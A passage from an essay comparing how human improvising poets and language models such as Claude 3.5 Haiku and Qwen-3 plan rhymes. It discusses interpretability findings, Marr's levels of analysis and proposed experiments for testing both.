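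Model size matters, but parameter count alone doesn't predict the result. Larger models rhyme more often, and a model that rhymes in a quarter of its couplets gives researchers few rhymes to redirect. In Qwen3, the ability to carry a sound ahead and the first signs of preparing for a word both strengthen up to 14 billion parameters. Use of the line break doesn't follow such a simple trend. It appears in Gemma 2 at 9 billion parameters but not at 2 billion, and in Gemma 3 at 27 billion but not at 12 billion. It doesn't appear in Qwen3 at 32 billion or Llama 3.1 at 70 billion. Ma and Rui therefore link it to the combination of architecture and scale, and leave open what sets Gemma 3 27B apart.

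Gemma 3 27B is the best model for repeating the Claude experiment in full, because two groups agree that its line break controls the rhyme, and steering there had some success with single words. None of these four studies injected an unrelated word such as "green" at that line break, had the model write the whole line, and then checked whether the middle words led up to it.

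## The same strategy or only the same result

No published study seems to have set people and language models the same rhyming task and then interfered with both. The closest is Holyoak's case study *Human versus artificial creativity* (2026). Holyoak, a cognitive scientist who also publishes poetry, compared his own poem with one that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote from the same prompt, the words of a dying prince who searches the ashes of his mistakes for a few specks of happiness. Holyoak took three and a half months to write his poem, and GPT-5 took a few seconds. Two expert poets, who didn't know which poem was which, both found Holyoak's nuanced and GPT-5's bland.

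In one short poem, Holyoak chose one rhyme word to fit an earlier line and another to fit a later line whose ending he had already picked. His first line ends in "rake", and the fifth had to rhyme with it. He found "flake" in a rhyming dictionary, and the word gave him the image of "last year's first snowflake", although it never snows where he lives. The last long stanza ends on "sifter", the title word, which he had chosen within minutes of having the idea. He needed an earlier line to rhyme with it, rejected "drifter" as too obvious and settled on "laughter".

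Holyoak concludes that people and models differ in their creative processes. He may be right, but he could observe only his own process. He knew where "flake" came from because he had looked it up, but for GPT-5 he had only the finished poem. The experts' preference doesn't show when GPT-5 chose its rhymes, and because it comes from one poet and one poem, it might not hold for others.

### The comparison part by part

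The table sets what live poets report about themselves beside what researchers have found inside models.

| | Live poets | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Where candidate words come from | Rhyme families learned by ear and practice, plus whatever is happening in the room | Patterns learned from written text |
| When the choice falls | Usually before the line | At the line break in about half of the Claude 3.5 Haiku poems, but mostly near the end of the line in Qwen-3 |
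| How the word is kept | In memory, where it can slip away | In the activity at one token, which later tokens can consult |
| Effect on earlier words | Can decide the subject of a whole stanza | Changes some words in the same line |
| How far ahead it reaches | A line or two for most rappers, up to ten lines for a *glosador* | One line in the experiments so far |
| Which rhyme word is free | Often both | Only the second, because researchers supply the first line |
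| What can still change | The plan, but not the words already sung | The plan, if researchers alter it, but not the words already written |

Models can write good rhymes and still be poor at spotting them. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) compared three large models, including Claude, with a much simpler program, RhymeTagger, at marking the rhymes in existing poems. RhymeTagger did better than all three in every language. One of the models' mistakes was to mark a ballad stanza, in which only the second and fourth lines rhyme, as two couplets, pairing words that don't rhyme. The researchers suspect that the models have no representation of sound, but the Llama study described earlier argues that such models do store the sounds of words. If they do, they may use that knowledge more easily when writing a rhyme than when labelling someone else's.

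The weakness is worse in languages with less text to learn from. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) tested models on strict rhyme in Modern Greek, the language of the Cretan couplets. Alone, the models succeeded in under 4% of attempts. When the researchers added a program that works out the sounds of Greek words and checks the rhymes, the success rate rose to 73.1%. A Cretan composer who matches *domátes* to *pelátes* makes that check by ear. Nobody has scored Cretan composers by the same rules, so the figures don't show how large the gap between them and the models is.

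Claude 3.5 Haiku's timing looks most like the poets', though it may not choose a single rhyme at the line break. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active there, so it may have kept both words available until it wrote "like". Poets also weigh alternatives, as Mendiluze did before he sang, but they describe having one ending in mind when they begin.

A poet who has thought of an ending must remember it while singing other words, and even Matas sometimes forgets his. A model doesn't have to keep the word active in the same way, because the activity at the line break remains available to every later token. Planning ahead should therefore be easier for a model than for a poet, which makes it more surprising that many open models seem to do so little of it.

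The planned word also seems to constrain the line less in those models. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme as they began a line, then stopped the steering and had the models supply the last word. The models went back to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, so the words they had written under steering had hardly committed them to the new one. The planned word constrains the writing far more in Díaz Pimienta's hummingbird stanza.

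How far ahead people plan depends on the form, and a *glosador* plans further ahead than most rappers. The experiments on models traced only the next rhyme word, so a model might plan a whole stanza without anyone having noticed.

A poet at a desk can change both the plan and the text. Researchers could give a model similar freedom by letting it write drafts, but the couplet experiments didn't allow drafts. They also didn't show whether a model ever drops a planned ending for a better one, as Matas does.

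### When someone else supplies the first line

The largest mismatch between the human and model evidence is in who chooses the first rhyme word. The researchers gave Claude a first line ending in "grab it", so they could test only how and when it found a match. A Cretan poet who wants to insult a café's customers starts with the Greek word for "customers", then looks for a rhyme to put in the line before it, and finds "tomatoes". The experiments can't detect whether Claude works this way, because the first line is already written.

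Even a poet who answers somebody else usually keeps this freedom. Sykäri describes an exchange at Sifakis's tavern in July 2004, after someone had stolen the bread from a bag on his door. Sifakis made a couplet blaming five or six hungry men. Two priests who had come for coffee replied in verse, both beginning with "They stole your bread". One rhymed *állo* (another) with *meghálo* (big), saying that Sifakis had found more bread before the problem grew. The other rhymed *pirázi* (matters) with *marázi*, saying that losing the bread doesn't matter but losing the food would be a disaster. The priests took over the subject and half a line, but each chose his own pair of rhymes.

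The closest human match to the carrot prompt is the Basque exercise in which the *bertsolari* completes a verse that someone else has begun. If Egaña is right that no strategy works there, even a champion improviser can't plan the end of the whole verse first. The singer may still choose the last word of each line before starting the line, as Sykäri's performers describe doing when they have to answer quickly. Claude appeared to compose its line this way, so the singer and Claude could be doing the same thing, but no one has asked *bertsolaris* whether they choose line endings first.

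Researchers could give a model the Cretan poet's freedom by asking it for a whole couplet that makes a particular point, such as that a café's customers are as bad as its owner. They would then look for "customers" in the model's activity before it writes the first line, and check whether suppressing the word at that point changes how the line ends. If the word is present and suppressing it changes the ending, the model has fitted the first rhyme to the second. If the model chooses rhymes one line at a time, it will probably start with the customers' faults and then have to find a rhyme for whatever word its first line ends on.

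### What "the same strategy" could mean

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that to understand an information-processing system, we should describe it at three levels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the computational level as the problem the system solves and why, and the algorithmic level as the procedure it uses. The implementation level is the machinery that carries out the procedure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the examples of computer code running on a laptop and a person sorting index cards by hand.

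Sorting cards shows why each level needs a separate answer. Two people can sort the same box of cards, one by repeatedly pulling out the next card in alphabetical order and the other by dealing the cards into piles by first letter. They solve the same problem with the same kind of brain and hands but follow different procedures. A computer that also sorts into piles follows the second person's procedure, but its machinery is different from that of both people.

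A poet and a model answering "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" both face the problem of finding a line that makes sense and ends in the right sound. But Marr's first level also includes the reason for solving the problem, and their reasons differ. Sifakis improvised a couplet about waking at eight because he wanted his guests to go home. A *glosador* wants the audience to laugh at an opponent. Claude had a first line to match and no point of its own to make, so the experiments cover only one part of the poet's problem, fitting words together.

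At a coarse level, a *bertsolari* and Claude 3.5 Haiku in the carrot couplet both find the ending, then compose a line that leads to it. Qwen-3 doesn't do this in most couplets, because it looks up the rhyme sound late. At a finer level, the match is doubtful even for Claude. Claude's sound features activated several candidate words together, and the researchers can trace their effects. Poets may also think of several candidates at once, but they can report only the ones they notice. Whether the two procedures are the same therefore depends on how detailed the description is, and the evidence on people is less detailed than the evidence on Claude.

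**The machinery.** A brain and a program that multiplies lists of numbers differ here, and no result about rhyme could change that.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the boundary between the last two levels, and the line break is an example. Storing a word at a token that later tokens attend to could count as part of Claude's procedure, in which case Claude differs from a singer who has to remember the word. It could also count as the machinery by which Claude follows the simple instruction "keep the ending available", which the singer follows too.

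The evidence also describes models and people at different levels. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that recent methods let researchers study a trained model's representations and algorithms, and the Claude experiments do this. Scans of rappers show which brain regions were more active, but only the rappers' own accounts describe a procedure. No experiment has yet connected that procedure to the brain's machinery in people.

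Psychologists draw a similar distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, reserved strong equivalence for systems that also use the same algorithm built from the same basic operations. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) consider his standard too demanding for comparing brains with computers and propose comparing seven features of the working process instead, including trial and revision, returning to a problem over time, and deciding which problems are worth solving.

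By Richardson and colleagues' measure, Holyoak is very different from GPT-5, since he spent months on his poem, abandoned plans and changed its form. Live improvisers fit the measure less well. A *bertsolari* has less than a minute to prepare and can't revise, although Richardson and colleagues would also count the years of practice beforehand. Their features are better suited to asking whether a model works as a poet does over a lifetime than to the narrower question of whether both choose "rabbit" before "starving".

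### The case for a shared strategy

The resemblance between Claude and the poets goes beyond the order of the words. In both, the ending affects the wording before it, as when Claude's "rabbit" features promoted "like". Both can also work towards an ending that someone else imposes, as Claude often did with injected words and a poet does with a *pie forzado*.

*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics about how much language models can teach us about human language, expects models and people to converge on similar mechanisms. Several critics object, in Marr's terms, that matching human behaviour doesn't show a matching procedure. One of them imagines boxes made by aliens and asks why anyone would expect what happens inside them to correspond to human thought. The paper accepts that the thought experiment fits the present situation but is more confident of convergence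 than he is. It discusses how people and models process sentences, and rhyme could turn out differently because it is a narrower skill that people learn partly by deliberate practice.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem in a way that people don't. A model that learned a general method of addition unlike the human one could still add. By the same reasoning, a Qwen-3 model that finds its rhymes late can still rhyme. This argument defends the model's ability but leaves open whether the model uses a poet's method, since it would apply equally well if the model used a completely different one.

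### The case for convergence

A rhyme leaves few choices for the end of a line and many for the beginning, so any system that writes rhyming lines does better to choose the ending first. For the same reason, people planning a wedding book the hall before they choose the flowers, and a program that fills a school timetable often starts with the class that fits the fewest rooms. A poet and a model could therefore both start with the rhyme without having anything else in common.

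Convergence can produce similar methods as well as similar results. Octopuses and humans separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, and these eyes are similar in design but wired differently. Claude and a *bertsolari* might likewise share the outline of a procedure because the task favours it. Both would then really choose a rhyme early, but that would tell us little about whether a model resembles a human mind in other ways.

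Predicting text one token at a time doesn't prevent a model from planning ahead. *Winter Garden*, an essay on language models, argues that a system can't sensibly choose the next token without a good idea of what may follow. A model that gets better at prediction should therefore get better at anticipating later text, including rhymes.

Programmers have also built rhyme-first composition directly into software. *Generating Topical Poetry* (Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes Hafez, a program that writes poems on any topic a user supplies. It first finds rhyming words related to the topic. It then maps out the word sequences that have the right metre and end in those words, and a neural network chooses among them. Hafez thus has its rhyme words before it writes a line, as a player of *bouts-rimés* does, but it chooses those words itself.

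*DeepRapper* (2021) describes a rap generator that writes lines in their normal order but produces the words within each line from right to left, so the rhyme always comes first. The designers chose this because a program that writes from left to right has to recognise when it has reached the end of a line before it can apply a rhyme. Qwen-3 writes from left to right, and its larger versions rely on their features for an approaching line end to recognise when the line is about to end.

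Hafez, a 2016 poetry program, chose its rhyme words before writing the lines because its designers programmed it to. The same order alone is therefore weak evidence that two systems are alike. Claude's case is more interesting because nobody programmed the order, so training must have produced it, but the structure of the task would still be enough to explain it.

Capable rhymers don't always seem to choose their rhyme words early, as we would expect if scarcity pushed every system strongly towards doing so. The largest Qwen-3 model that Hanna and Ameisen traced rhymes most of its couplets with little sign of preparing for the ending, and experienced Finnish freestylists can turn their planning off. Early choice makes rhyming easier but isn't necessary, so something besides scarcity must explain why Claude does it and Qwen-3 mostly doesn't.

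### Whether a model could have learnt it from poems

Claude may have picked up the habit of planning rhymes from the poems it was trained on, but published poems don't record the order in which their authors chose the words. Richardson and colleagues make the general point that models learn from finished human work, which mostly leaves out the failed attempts, objections and changes of mind behind it.

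Poe wrote an essay about the method, Egaña wrote an article about it, and many guides tell beginners to choose their rhymes first. But a model can learn to describe a procedure without following it. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of how it adds, and Anthropic's researchers suggest that it learns to explain and learns to add by different processes. Similarly, a model trained on Egaña's article might recommend thinking of the end first and still choose its own rhymes late.

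Poems could also teach the method indirectly, because a poet who chooses the rhyme first leaves traces of it in the earlier words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has read "grab it" and expects the next line to end in "rabbit" with a probability of 0.7 and in "habit" with a probability of 0.3. Suppose also that poets who write "His hunger was" continue with "like" half the time when heading for "rabbit" and a tenth of the time when heading for "habit". The model should then give "like" a probability of

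0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38.

If "like" follows those three words only a tenth of the time in general, a model that anticipates the rhyme gives it almost four times the probability that a model that doesn't would. Training rewards that improvement. If the poets had all chosen their rhymes late, the sound of the first line would not have influenced the middle of the second, and anticipating the rhyme wouldn't have helped the model predict "like".

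On this account, the model learns to anticipate words because poets did, although it never sees a poet choosing one. It is unknown how much of Claude's behaviour comes from this. Maar and colleagues could change a model's answer to a question (for example, "whale") with the same kind of steering that changed its rhymes. This suggests a general ability to prepare for a coming word, which verse may only make easier to see. Hanna and Ameisen expect later training to encourage planning, and that training wouldn't need a poet's example either.

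Rhyme generators can be used to separate these explanations because their designers know the order in which they choose words. Researchers could produce two large collections of couplets, one with a program that picks the endings first, as Hafez does, and one with a program that writes each line for its sense and then finds the best available rhyme for the last word. They would train identical models, one on each collection, and look for planned words at the line break. If only the model trained on rhyme-first verse planned ahead, it would have learned to do so from traces in the text. If both did, the rhyme constraint would be enough. The models would have to be large enough to plan at all, which could make the experiment expensive.

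### Tests that people and models could both take

A fair test has to do more than compare finished couplets. Richardson and colleagues discuss Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices better than models designed for the individual tasks. But it often still matches those choices when the instructions are missing or misleading, so it apparently doesn't use the instructions' meaning. Similarly, a model could produce couplets that look improvised without composing them as an improviser does.

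Researchers could first collect couplets for which they know when the writer chose the final word. For one set, they would tell the writer that word before the second line begins, as in a *pie forzado*. For another, they would hide the last word of the opening line until the writer has one word left to add. A person would hear a bleep in place of "grab it", and a model would see a blank. They would also collect ordinary couplets, written without either constraint. Other people would then see only the second line of each couplet, with its last word removed, and guess that word. This extends the regeneration test that Maar and colleagues used on models. If people guessed the endings of a writer's ordinary lines about as often as they did when the word was prescribed, that writer probably chooses early. If they guessed them no more often than when the rhyme was hidden, the writer probably chooses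 late.

Rarer rhyme families would put late choice under more strain. Return to the writer who has 40 sensible words for the last place and a vocabulary of 10,000. If *f* of those words belong to the rhyme family, the chance that at least one of the 40 rhymes is

1 − (1 − *f* / 10,000)^40.

That is about 87% for a family of 500, 18% for a family of 50 and 2% for a family of 5. As families shrink, the success rate should fall sharply for a writer who chooses the rhyme late and more gently for one who chooses it first, because even a family of five usually includes a word that could end some sentence about the subject. Comparing how steeply the rates fall would avoid the problem of people and models starting at different skill levels.

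A model may fail at a rare Greek rhyme because it hasn't learned which words rhyme, so this test could make ignorance look like late choice. Each writer would first have to list the words in each rhyme family, and the researchers would keep only the families that writer could list. They would also have to make clear in the prompt that each model should rhyme. Jacopin found that his small base models never rhymed with a bare prompt but rhymed 78% of the time after a prompt that led them into rhyming.

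Changing the rhyme halfway through the line would test what the writer has already fixed. Researchers can do this to people by crossing out the word on the rapper's screen, as described earlier, and to models by steering. They could also compare a small change with a larger one. Replacing "rabbit" with "habit" changes the word but keeps the sound, while replacing it with "green" changes both. A sound-first writer should cope easily with "habit" and badly with "green". A rhyme-first writer should have trouble with either, and a late chooser with neither unless the change comes near the end of the line. The researchers would have to judge the result by how coherent the finished sentence is, because a rapper may hesitate while a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for every token.

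The last test is where the weak line falls. Poets who begin from the argument, as Kajo does, put the filler in the first line. In the model experiments, forced phrases such as "a testament to stick" come at the end of the second line, but the researchers had supplied the first line, so the forced phrases could only appear in the second.

Researchers could instead ask poets and models for complete couplets on the same subjects and have readers rate how much each line says. Weak opening lines would suggest that the writer started from the second line, and strained endings would suggest that the writer started from the first. The best line of a joke also comes last, even without rhyme, so each writer should produce some unrhymed pairs of lines for comparison. A model might still write a weak opening line because the couplets it learned from have one. To check whether the weakness came from planning,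 researchers could suppress the second rhyme word in the model's activity before it writes the opening line, though they can't do this with poets.
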